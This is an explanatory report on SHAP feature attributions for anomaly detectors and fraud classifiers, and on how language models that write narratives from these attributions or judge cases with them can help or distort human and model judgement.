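# SHAP values and other feature attributions as input to language models, and their effect on judgement

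## What are feature attributions, and why give them to a language model?

A feature attribution is a signed number that measures how much one input to a predictive model changed the model's output in a single case. A model that rates bank accounts for fraud may use hundreds of inputs, such as the age of the account or the number of transfers last week. Attributions divide the score among those inputs. Inputs that raised the score get positive numbers, and inputs that lowered it get negative ones. The usual method today is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on arithmetic from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

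In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to pass these numbers to large language models. Usually the model writes a short prose explanation for a reader who would struggle with the numbers. Sometimes it decides the case itself, using the numbers as evidence. There is now enough work on prose explanations for a systematic review, *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025). Both kinds of system are easy to build and their output reads well, but it is much harder to establish whether they help people or language models make better decisions.

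### Alerts without reasons

An anomaly detector is a model that scores how unusual a case is and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The case can be a login, a card payment or a minute of readings from a pump. Organisations use detectors because the cases far outnumber the people who could look at them. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that a customer is a money mule, somebody whose account criminals use to move stolen funds. Analysts can investigate about 100 of them, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, and the bank takes no action until a person has reviewed the customer. (Strictly speaking the bank's model is a classifier, which learned from confirmed mules and cleared customers. The analysts' problem is the same.)

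A score alone puts a case in those analysts' queue without showing why the model flagged it. An account can score 0.93 because of its age, a burst of small deposits or its links to other suspicious customers, and the OCBC model has 280 features to check.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) use "alert processing" to mean deciding whether a positive prediction is right. They hypothesised that attributions could make this easier in three ways, and then tested those hypotheses. A reviewer might doubt an alert if a feature that seems irrelevant has a large attribution, or take a second look at a feature they had overlooked if its attribution is large. Attributions could also shorten the list of features to consider when a case has more than a person can hold in mind.

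The best example of why attributions are useful is a few years older. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The attributions for one post revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure didn't show. The prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

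In that example, the attributions described the classifier, and a human reader recognised that "Posting" is a silly reason. An attribution table for a wrong alert adds up just as well as one for a right alert, because the method explains the output whether or not it is correct. So a reviewer benefits from the table mainly by adding information the detector lacks, such as the fact that this account runs the nightly backup.

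### How SHAP divides a score

Take an invented alert. Overnight a company's detector flags one user account, on which three things stand out: it sent 4.2 GB of data out of the network, it logged in at 03:00, and it had six failed logins. Suppose that one could run the detector with any of these features switched off, that is, with an ordinary value in its place. The scores come out like this:

| Other features present | Score without the failed logins | Score with six failed logins |
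|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4.2 GB sent | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 03:00 login | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The alert has all three features, so it scores 0.65, which is 0.55 above the 0.10 that the detector gives when none is present. The transfer's share of that 0.55 depends on the order in which the features are added. Adding the transfer first raises the score by 0.20, but adding it after the 03:00 login raises the score by 0.50, because a big transfer at an odd hour has a far larger effect than either feature alone. Neither order is more correct than the other. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley addressed the same problem in 1953 for members of a coalition dividing what they earn together. He averaged each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined.

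Three features can be added in six orders. The transfer adds 0.20 in the three orders where it comes before the 03:00 login and 0.50 in the three where it comes after, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.35. The login adds 0.10 when it comes before the transfer and 0.40 when it comes after, which averages to +0.25. The failed logins subtract 0.05 in every order, so their value is −0.05.

The general formula, for a set *N* of *M* features, is

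$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present, and the term in square brackets is what feature *i* adds to that set. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, it equals 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each one-feature set and 1/3 for the two-feature set. For the transfer, this gives 0.20/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.50/3, which is 0.35 again.

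The attributions, added to a starting point, recover the output exactly:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The starting point φ₀ is the base value, the model's output when it has no information about the features. The base value and the attributions add up to the model's output, which in the invented alert is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.65. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property local accuracy. They proved that only one set of additive attributions satisfies both it and two other requirements. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its attribution must not decrease.

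Several popular measures violate consistency, even though it seems an obvious requirement. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two small decision trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. The second tree is the same as the first except that a cough adds extra risk of its own. An earlier method for explaining single predictions of trees gave the cough less credit in the second tree than in the first.

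Uniqueness is a strong selling point, and it is easy to take it for more than it is. The theorem settles the attributions once somebody has settled what *v*(*S*) means, and most real models cannot run with an input missing. Software therefore fills the gap with values from background data, a set of reference cases, and a different set can give different attributions for the same alert. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. (Isolation forests and autoencoders, two common kinds of anomaly detector, bring complications of their own.)

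Two other common methods are LIME and TreeSHAP. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many altered copies of a case and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the attributions. TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees without going through every subset of features. Exact values for the OCBC model would be infeasible without a shortcut of this kind, because 280 features have about 10⁸⁴ subsets.

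### Reading an attribution

Even a correct SHAP table invites misreading, and whoever turns the table into words can pass the misreading on.

In the invented alert, the transfer alone adds 0.20 and the 03:00 login alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. People seem to find this fair. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online participants to divide a 60-point rise in risk between a fever and a cough that raised risk only when they occurred together, an even split was the most common answer. A security analyst, however, wants to know that the combination is suspicious, and a table listing +0.35 and +0.25 doesn't show this. Lundberg and colleagues also propose SHAP interaction values, which list joint effects separately but require a number for every pair of features.

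Removing the transfer lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.15, a drop of 0.50, but it is easy to mistake the transfer's attribution of +0.35 for the size of that drop. Subtracting 0.35 from 0.65 would give the analyst a score of 0.30 without the transfer, twice the correct figure. Sarpong and Commey count the confusion of attributions with causal effects among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Even the correct drop of 0.50 describes only the detector's behaviour and does not show whether anyone stole data.

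SHAP values can also be misread because their units differ between models. The invented values are on the same scale as the score, but for many classifiers, including OCBC's, SHAP values are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the case is positive. A value of +0.34 then multiplies the odds by 1.4, which is not the same as adding 34 percentage points to the probability. It raises a probability of 10% to about 13.5%, and one of 50% to about 58%.

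The negative value for the six failed logins could correctly describe how the detector works, even though failed logins seem like a warning. Service accounts, which programs use to log in automatically, often retry over and over after a password has expired. If the detector was trained on many such accounts, repeated failures can lower the score. That pattern may not apply to the account at hand. If the account belongs to a person in the finance department, the negative value is a reason to think that 0.65 is too low.

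Reviewers do reason like this. In an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, students checked a classifier's predictions, based on census data, of whether a person earned more than $50,000. One group noticed that a positive capital gain had lowered the predicted probability, found this counter-intuitive, and so gave the low probability less weight. This was sensible if the students were right about capital gains and the classifier was wrong.

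### The language model as writer and as judge

OCBC first gave its analysts the score and a SHAP chart. The analysts found the charts slow to read and needed to know the model's feature definitions to make sense of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature named `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum` with a SHAP value of +0.34. The bank then added a language model, which would describe such an entry as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". This is easier to understand, but it omits the SHAP value, so the reader can't tell how much the spike mattered.

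Here the language model is a *writer*. It turns a table of attributions, usually accompanied by the feature values and the prediction being explained, into a prose explanation called a narrative. The narrative depends on the prompt, but the basic arrangement has changed little since *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (Zeng and Zhu, 2024), which paired each feature with its SHAP value and passed the list to Mistral 7B, a small open model. In one example, the narrative attributes a *Titanic* passenger's high predicted chance of survival to her being a woman in first class, and adds that such passengers historically survived more often.

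That last remark isn't in the attributions, so the language model would have to add it from general knowledge. Such additions are much of the appeal, because they turn a bare list of contributions into a story that makes sense, but they are also a risk. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), whose prompt asks for them, gives the hypothetical example of a SHAP table that misleadingly suggests exercise is bad for one's health. A language model told to explain why each feature contributed will then try to explain why exercise is harmful.

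The other use is as a *judge*, where the language model receives the case and the attributions and makes its own decision. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with hospital records instead of alerts. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model, had to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury. In some conditions, its prompt included the five features with the largest SHAP values from a conventional classifier, along with the size and direction of each value. Qwen gave a yes or no answer, its confidence and a ranking of the most important features.

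A judge of this kind doesn't need a narrative, and a good one isn't evidence of good judgement. Dasula and colleagues describe a pattern they call shallow adoption. When Qwen was given the attributions but no worked examples, it listed most of the same features as the classifier, though often in a different order, and almost always gave the shared features the same direction, but its yes-or-no answers barely changed. Someone who read only those lists would have overestimated how much the attributions affected the answers.

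Some experiments use language models in both roles. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models write narratives about forecasts of household electricity use, then had the same models act as readers and decide things such as how far off a forecast was. As readers, the models stand in for human non-experts. This makes it easy to collect thousands of decisions, but it remains unclear how far the results apply to people.

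### Four senses of a good explanation

Researchers praise explanations for at least four qualities. The terms for these qualities overlap badly from paper to paper, so they need fixed definitions.

*Fidelity* is agreement between the attributions and the explained model's behaviour, and it doesn't involve the language model. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means the explanation must match the explained model near the case in question, even if it fails elsewhere. The SHAP table has fidelity if the detector's score responds to transfers and odd hours as the table implies.

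*Faithfulness* is agreement between the narrative and the attribution table it describes. Many papers use the word for what this report calls fidelity. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues apply it to the step from table to text, and check whether the narrative gives the features' order of importance, directions and values correctly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a narrative about a student's predicted grade that fails all three checks. It gives one feature the value 5 where the table has 4, turns a negative contribution into a positive one, and swaps two features in the ranking. The wrong direction, or sign error, is probably the most damaging of the three, because it turns a reason against the output into a reason for it.

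*Text quality* is how clear, coherent and plausible the narrative is, whether or not it is true. For the invented alert, the sentence "A large transfer, a login at 03:00 and six failed logins all raised the account's score" is clear and matches what people believe about failed logins. But it contains a sign error, because the failed logins *lowered* the score. The faithful version sounds like a mistake. When an entry is surprising, a false account of it can be more plausible than a faithful one, and surprising entries are the ones a reviewer most needs to see. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) has one language model write narratives and another grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, then adds up the grades. Adding them can blur the difference between faithfulness and text quality, because only accuracy and completeness depend on the table.

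*Usefulness* is the measured effect of an explanation on the decisions of whoever receives it. Measuring it requires a comparison in which only the explanation changes. At OCBC, the share of reviewed alerts that turned out to be genuine mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% under the new system, but the new system introduced a new classifier along with the narratives, so the rise doesn't show whether the narratives helped. The analysts also said the narratives made triage less tiring, which is a benefit but doesn't measure the effect on their decisions. Zeng and Zhu reported that their texts were clearer than raw SHAP values and left a user study for later, which was typical of early work on narratives.

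None of the four guarantees the next. A narrative can faithfully describe a table that misrepresents the detector. It can also be faithful to a high-fidelity table and pleasant to read, yet change no decisions. It can even make decisions worse, most often through *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Zeng and Zhu already warned that readers might rely too heavily on the explanations without understanding the underlying model.

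### When accuracy stays the same and judgement gets worse

Suppose a detector produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Without any text, the reviewer accepts 85% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With a narrative attached, those rates rise to 95% and 90%.

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 | 76 |
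| Right outputs rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The reviewer's accuracy is 78% both with and without the text, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect. If asked, the reviewer would probably say the text helped, since work goes faster when one agrees with nearly everything. But the reviewer accepts 18 wrong outputs with the text, up from 10 without it. The reviewer was 35 percentage points more likely to accept a right output than a wrong one before the text was added, and now barely distinguishes between them, with a gap of 5 points. Accepting every output unread would have given 80% accuracy.

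To *improve* judgement, an explanation has to help its reader tell right outputs from wrong ones. It *distorts* judgement when it moves the reader towards acceptance or rejection regardless of whether the output is right, as the text does here. How much a distortion matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection, the reviewer in the example is no worse off. If it is three times as bad, the weighted error total rises from 42 to 58.

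The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Lukassen and colleagues asked their LLM judges to mark electricity forecasts as reliable or unreliable. On ordinary forecasts, the judges were right 95% of the time without a narrative and 98% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Other forecasts were made from deliberately corrupted inputs, so the judges should have marked them as unreliable. They did so 30% of the time without a narrative and 15% with one.

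## How are attributions computed for an anomaly detector, and when are they wrong?

SHAP divides a number among a model's input features. For a fraud classifier, the obvious number is the predicted probability of fraud, which the model learned to estimate from labelled cases. Most anomaly detectors learn from unlabelled data and don't produce such a probability. They produce some measure of how badly a case fits the usual pattern. Whoever sets up the attributions has to choose which measure to explain, and that choice determines what a positive or negative attribution means.

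### What there is to explain without a label

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on mostly normal data, it rebuilds normal cases well and unusual ones badly. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared gaps between each real value *x*ᵢ and its rebuilt value *x*′ᵢ:

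$$L(x,x')=\sum_{i}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

One option is to explain the model's error on the whole case. *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems* (Oswal, Shinde and Murli, 2025) does this for an autoencoder that monitors a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. Each case is a window of 12 readings from every device, which makes 612 inputs, and the SHAP values divide the window's error among them. Explaining one window takes about 9,400 runs of the model, or 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU. A positive value means that the input made the window look more anomalous, as most readers would assume.

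Another option is to explain how the autoencoder rebuilt a single feature. If it rebuilt a 4.2 GB transfer as 0.1 GB, SHAP values can divide the rebuilt amount among the other features to show why it was so low. A positive value then means that a feature raised the rebuilt amount, which can make the transfer look either more or less anomalous.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random, one feature at a time, and counts the cuts needed to separate a case from all the others. This count is a measure of normality, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. If the training values are −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 100, a random cut between the lowest and the highest has a 98% chance of falling between 0.5 and 100, which isolates the 100 immediately. The value 0.3 has neighbours on both sides, so it needs at least two cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts, called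 the path length, over many random trees, and the cases with short average paths are the anomalies.

The sign can therefore be reversed, as it is in common software. scikit-learn's *_iforest.py*, which implements the method, describes its score as "The lower, the more abnormal." Normal cases score close to 0 and outliers close to −1, which is the opposite of the score in the original isolation-forest paper. A feature that makes a case look anomalous lowers this score, so its attribution is negative. SNAD's *Feature Signature*, the documentation for another isolation-forest package, also warns that the features most responsible for marking a case as an anomaly have negative contributions.

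Suppose an isolation forest, in which lower scores are more anomalous, gives an average account −0.45 and a flagged account −0.65. The attributions are −0.18 for a large transfer, −0.07 for a login at 03:00 and +0.05 for failed logins. The transfer and the odd hour caused the alert, while the failed logins moved the score toward normal. A language model told that positive values raise the anomaly score will read all three backwards and present the failed logins as the reason for the alert. A check that compares the explanation with the attributions under the same instruction will miss the error.

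Two checks, which take a few minutes, can rule out misreading the sign of the attributions. The base value and the attributions have to add up to one of the detector's outputs, so their sum shows which output the software explained. An absurd test case, such as an account that sent 900 GB, then shows which sign means "anomalous".

### Features that contribute and features that offset

The best-known method for autoencoders comes from Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*. They also tried attributing the total error, and found that the features with the highest SHAP values were usually the ones with the highest reconstruction errors. They took this as a good sign for SHAP. But an analyst can read the errors straight off the autoencoder, so attributions that repeat them add little. Their method explains the badly rebuilt features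 one at a time instead:

1. Run the case through the autoencoder and rank the features by reconstruction error. Keep the top ones until they cover a chosen share of the total, 80% in the version that experts saw.
2. For each of these features, treat the autoencoder as a model that predicts only that feature's value. Kernel SHAP then computes how much every other feature moved the prediction. (Kernel SHAP is an approximation that works on any model. It runs the model with many different subsets of features replaced by background values and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.)
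3. Compare the real value with the rebuilt one, and use the comparison to interpret the signs.
4. Show the strongest features in a table, in red if they contributed to the anomaly and in blue if they offset it.

The third step uses the signs of the SHAP values to classify each feature as contributing to the anomaly or offsetting it. A feature contributes if it pushed the rebuilt value away from the real one, and offsets if it pushed the rebuilt value closer to the real one.

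| | Positive SHAP value | Negative SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Real value above the rebuilt value | Offsets the anomaly | Contributes to it |
| Real value below the rebuilt value | Contributes to it | Offsets the anomaly |

In one example, a healthy man of 30 who was recently in a car accident is prescribed a large amount of painkillers. The amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. His age, his clean medical history and a previous prescription five days earlier all pulled the reconstructed amount down, away from the true value, so they contributed to the anomaly. The accident pulled it up, so it offset the anomaly.

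Being 30 and having no illnesses are "contributing" features here because they led the autoencoder to expect a small prescription. Neither is unusual in itself, so a narrative that called the patient's age unusual would be wrong, even though age is in the red column. The blue column may be more valuable to a reviewer because it includes the accident, which is a good reason to prescribe painkillers.

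### How well the method did

Antwarg and colleagues evaluated it in four ways, and the results are more mixed than their summary suggests.

At a car manufacturer, experts received the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 warranty claims, each with its coloured table. Four of them said in interviews that the tables showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained the anomaly. The study had no comparison group without tables, so it doesn't show whether the tables improved the experts' decisions.

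To test the method against known answers, Antwarg and colleagues made artificial data in which the fifth feature is always the sum of the first two, and the sixth the sum of the next two. They set the autoencoder's weights by hand to match these rules and created 5,000 anomalies by overwriting one of the sums with a random number. The method recovered the right set of features in all but seven cases, and in those it missed one feature. A larger background set fixed all seven. The test doesn't show whether the signs were correct, because the researchers did not separate contributing features from offsetting ones.

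Next they replaced some features in two real datasets with random noise. A good explanation shouldn't include these noise features, and SHAP-based explanations ranked them significantly lower than LIME-based ones did.

Finally, they replaced the features that an explanation named and measured how far the anomaly score fell. Features chosen with SHAP gave better results than those chosen with LIME or at random in all three tests, sometimes by very little. On credit-card transactions, replacing the chosen features with average values lowered the average score from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with SHAP, 0.0189 with LIME and 0.0181 with random features, so random choice achieved 90% of SHAP's reduction. On simulated network attacks, the same replacement raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006 with SHAP, 0.0017 with random features and 0.0023 with LIME. Using the autoencoder's own rebuilt values instead of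 averages lowered it to 0.0003 with SHAP and 0.0004 with LIME or random features.

### Background data can reverse a sign

The background data caused those seven failures, not the autoencoder. SHAP uses background data to represent a feature's absence. The effect can be checked by hand with a simple detector that scores 0.02 for every gigabyte an account sends, so that a 20 GB transfer scores 0.40. For a linear score like this one, the SHAP value is the weight (here 0.02) times the difference between the account's value and the background average.

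| Background data | Average transfer | Base value | SHAP value of the 20 GB transfer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | 1 GB | 0.02 | +0.38 | 0.40 |
| Backup servers | 40 GB | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Both tables are correct, because the account sent far more than staff usually do and far less than backup servers usually do. But the transfer will be described as raising the score in a narrative written from the first table and as lowering it in one written from the second. If neither narrative includes the comparison group, the reader can't reconcile them.

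In practice, people rarely choose the background group so deliberately. Antwarg and colleagues used 200 cases from the dataset without selecting them in any particular way, and flagged the choice as an open problem. With a random sample, the attribution depends on which accounts are drawn. The 20 GB transfer gets +0.34 if 5 of 100 background accounts are backup servers and the rest are staff, but +0.26 if 15 are backup servers.

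Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, tried to remove this instability by choosing background data to suit each anomaly. Their detectors forecast the next hour's electricity use from the previous 48 hours, with ten features per hour, and raise an alert when the forecast misses by an unusual amount. For each alert, the method uses the 100 most similar 48-hour stretches in the training data as the background. The similarity measure gives more weight to features that matter more to a separate forecasting model.

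The comparison with random background data covered five buildings (a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office), ten forecasting models and five attribution methods. The variability of the attributions fell by about 38% on average. It fell in all 25 combinations of building and attribution method, and the difference was statistically significant in 15 of them. The reductions ranged from 4.2% for LIME at the shop to 80.3% for a SHAP variant at the factory. For Kernel SHAP, they ranged from 32% to 70%.

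In one alert from the home, the model forecast 1.60 and the true value was 4.75. The month and other date features dominated the explanation when the background data was random, while recent consumption and the weather dominated when it was similar. Since the forecast was too low, positive SHAP values raised it towards the true value and so offset the anomaly, by the same rule as in the painkiller example. A reader who took positive to mean "suspicious" would have blamed the wrong features.

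The 38% measures stability. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger did not test whether the steadier attributions are more correct, though recent consumption and weather do sound like better reasons than the month. They measured how much a feature's importance varied across different anomalies, and it should vary somewhat, since different anomalies can have different causes. Similar background data also shrink attributions in general, because there is less difference left to explain. If the background for the 20 GB transfer consisted of other accounts that sent about 20 GB, the SHAP value for transfer size would be close to zero every time, which would be stable but would hide the reason for the alert. The energy detectors partly avoid this problem because the surprise is in the next hour's consumption, which isn't one of the inputs used for matching. The problem remains for a detector that scores the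 inputs themselves.

### Cases that could not exist

When SHAP fills in absent features from background data, it usually ignores the values of the features that are still present, so it can create a case that could never occur. In the artificial data with the sums, one normal row has 0.35 and 0.24 as its first two features and 0.59 as their total. If the 0.35 is replaced with 0.80 from another normal row, the parts add up to 1.04 but the total is still 0.59. This hybrid row breaks the rule that the autoencoder learned, so it gets a high anomaly score.

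This is a problem for any model with correlated inputs, and seems especially so for anomaly detectors, which are built to react to combinations that don't normally occur. SHAP values are averages over thousands of such hybrids, so they can describe the detector's arithmetic exactly but give a reviewer little information about how it treats real accounts.

Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-XAI*, propose conditional attributions as a remedy. Instead of filling a gap with any background value, they fill it with values that are plausible given the features still present:

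$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

Here *x*_S are the known features and *X*_S̄ are the ones to fill in. In the example, the total is 0.59 and the second part is 0.24, so the only sensible value for the first part is 0.35, and no impossible row appears. For each case, HiFi-XAI finds similar training cases, fits a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions to them, and draws the missing values from it. A small language model, Gemma 2B, then turns the top features into text.

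Awasthi and colleagues tested attribution methods on five classifiers of network attacks. They removed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how many attacks the classifier then missed. On one dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, removing HiFi-XAI's top 30 features cut the share of attacks that a random forest caught by 63 percentage points, while removing SHAP's top 30 cut it by 1 point. The classifiers were trained with labels, so these results are only indirect evidence about anomaly detectors.

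A gap that large is hard to believe, because the dataset has only 46 features and the SHAP ranking would have had to pick 30 that hardly matter. The two figures also come from separately trained random forests, since Awasthi and colleagues rebuilt the SHAP systems from published descriptions. A more basic problem is that the algorithm, as printed, draws values from the model of similar cases without conditioning on the known features. That conditioning was supposed to prevent impossible combinations. The rankings also average the absolute size of the attributions over many cases, so the tests don't show whether the signs are right or whether any single alert gets a good explanation.

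Even a perfect conditional method can credit a feature that the detector ignores. Suppose that the gigabyte detector also receives the length of each session but doesn't use it, and that session length and gigabytes always rise together, so knowing one is as good as knowing the other. Against staff accounts, conditional attributions split the +0.38 evenly, giving +0.19 to each feature. Ordinary SHAP gives session length zero, which correctly reflects how the detector works, but it runs the detector on sessions that can't happen.

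A software setting may determine which of these a team gets. According to its documentation, SHAP's TreeExplainer has a parameter that selects among several assumptions about how features depend on each other.

### From attribution to cause

Attributions describe a detector, but they are easily misread as a diagnosis of the account, pump or patient it monitors. Researchers make this mistake too, as when Oswal and colleagues write that their system pinpoints the "root causes" of anomalies in the water-treatment testbed.

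In one attack that the paper describes in detail, somebody manipulated a chemical sensor's readings, which caused a pump to shut down. The sensor had the highest average SHAP value, about 0.0096, followed by the pump with 0.0007. The attributions therefore ranked the right device first for this attack, but the researchers knew that only because the attack log showed where the trouble had started. The attributions rank the two devices by their effect on the reconstruction error, which doesn't show whether the sensor caused the shutdown or the shutdown changed the sensor's readings. The model detected 31 of the 41 attacks in the dataset, and the paper examines the attributions for two.

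Artificial data from Antwarg and colleagues show how the whole error can fall on the wrong feature. One row contains two parts, 0.35 and 0.24, and their total, 0.59. Suppose the total is corrupted to 0.90. One of their hand-built autoencoders predicts the total by adding the parts. It predicts 0.59 but the row contains 0.90, so the whole error correctly falls on the total. Another predicts the first part by subtracting the second from the total. It predicts 0.66 but the row contains 0.35, so the whole error falls on the first part, which was not changed.

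Both autoencoders rebuild normal rows perfectly, and both flag the anomaly. An analyst using the second one would read that the first feature is much lower than expected and look for a fault in a healthy sensor. The researchers counted such an explanation as correct because it listed all three related features. That standard is reasonable for narrowing down a search, but it isn't enough for a sentence that names one feature as the cause.

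### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can give different answers for the same case and the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Often each method correctly answers a different question. For example, a detector's score might rise by 0.05 per gigabyte sent, up to 10 GB, and then stay flat at 0.50. If an account sends 20 GB and the background is a constant 1 GB, SHAP gives the transfer +0.45, the whole difference from a normal account's score. Gradient × input, which multiplies the slope of the score at the case by the distance from the background, gives it zero because the curve is flat at 20 GB. Both results are correct, because the transfer accounts for the alert but sending one more gigabyte would not change the score.

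Attribution methods that share assumptions can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them does not guarantee that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions with the effects of real interventions, in a language model rather than an anomaly detector. SHAP, gradient × input and the related method integrated gradients agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects.

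### Size is easier to get right than direction

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, on sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to translate the activity at one layer into 32,768 features that are easier to interpret. The autoencoder was not used to detect anomalies. They then trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers.

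To measure the features' actual effects, the researchers increased 116 of them in GPT-2, one at a time, and recorded how far each increase shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". In the table below, "Importance" is the rank correlation between the size of an attribution and the size of the effect. "Direction" also takes their signs into account.

| Attribution | Importance | Direction |
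|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Raw weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP was modestly informative about which features mattered. About direction it was no better than chance, since neither negative figure differs significantly from zero.

This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. SHAP explained the classifiers, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself, so a poor match doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribed them. The SHAP values in the table are also averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, such an average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and in the background data. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The raw weights,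 which don't involve this averaging, predicted the direction of the effects much better.

An explanation of an alert concerns a single case, so the results for single sentences are more relevant. For these, the researchers switched features off and looked only at those active in the sentence. The correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear classifier and 0.09 with the neural network. Both results are better than those for the averaged attributions, which did worse than chance in this test, but they are a weak basis for telling anyone which way a feature pushed the output.

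Attributions were also much better at identifying something added than something missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added words of praise or criticism, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the only emotional word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. If the same holds for detectors, alerts about an absence, such as a backup that didn't run, will be the hardest to explain.

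The sign of an attribution matters more in prose than in a chart. A bar chart can show a value of −0.01 as a bar so short that readers ignore it. A different background sample might change that value to +0.01. Narratives usually describe a feature as having "raised" or "lowered" the score, and they often leave out the numbers, so readers can't tell a value of −0.01 from one of −0.40.

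## How does an attribution table become a written explanation?

To turn attributions into a narrative, someone has to put them into a prompt and decide what other information to include and how much the language model may add. The money-mule system at OCBC is a good example of the whole process because Zhang and colleagues published the system prompt and two of the resulting narratives.

### From a score to a narrative

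The bank's classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees into one score. Most of its 280 features describe a customer's transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. When a score above 0.8 raises an alert, TreeSHAP computes a SHAP value for every feature. The language model receives the ten features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative, along with each feature's name, the customer's value, the SHAP value and its direction.

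The prompt also contains the score and its percentile, a description of each feature, and the median and 90th percentile of that feature across all cases. The model's task is to describe, in plain language, "potential suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model may cite only the ten features, must link every red flag to the features behind it, and must not speculate.

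One published narrative mentions a surge of transactions in the past week and five open accounts. It adds that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", and suggests that this could point to an attempt to use established accounts for crime. The 32 years are probably the customer's age rather than the age of an account, since the classifier's most important feature overall is `days_since_birth`. If so, the language model misread a feature that the prompt described, and then speculated about a motive despite the ban. The customer did turn out to be a mule, so the alert was correct even if this reason for it was not.

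A prompt that asks for red flags leaves little room for negative attributions. Neither published narrative identifies anything that lowered the score. The second lists a "relatively low total transaction value" among its grounds for suspicion. Zhang and colleagues found that low transaction activity consistently lowered scores, so the narrative may have presented a reason against the alert as support for it.

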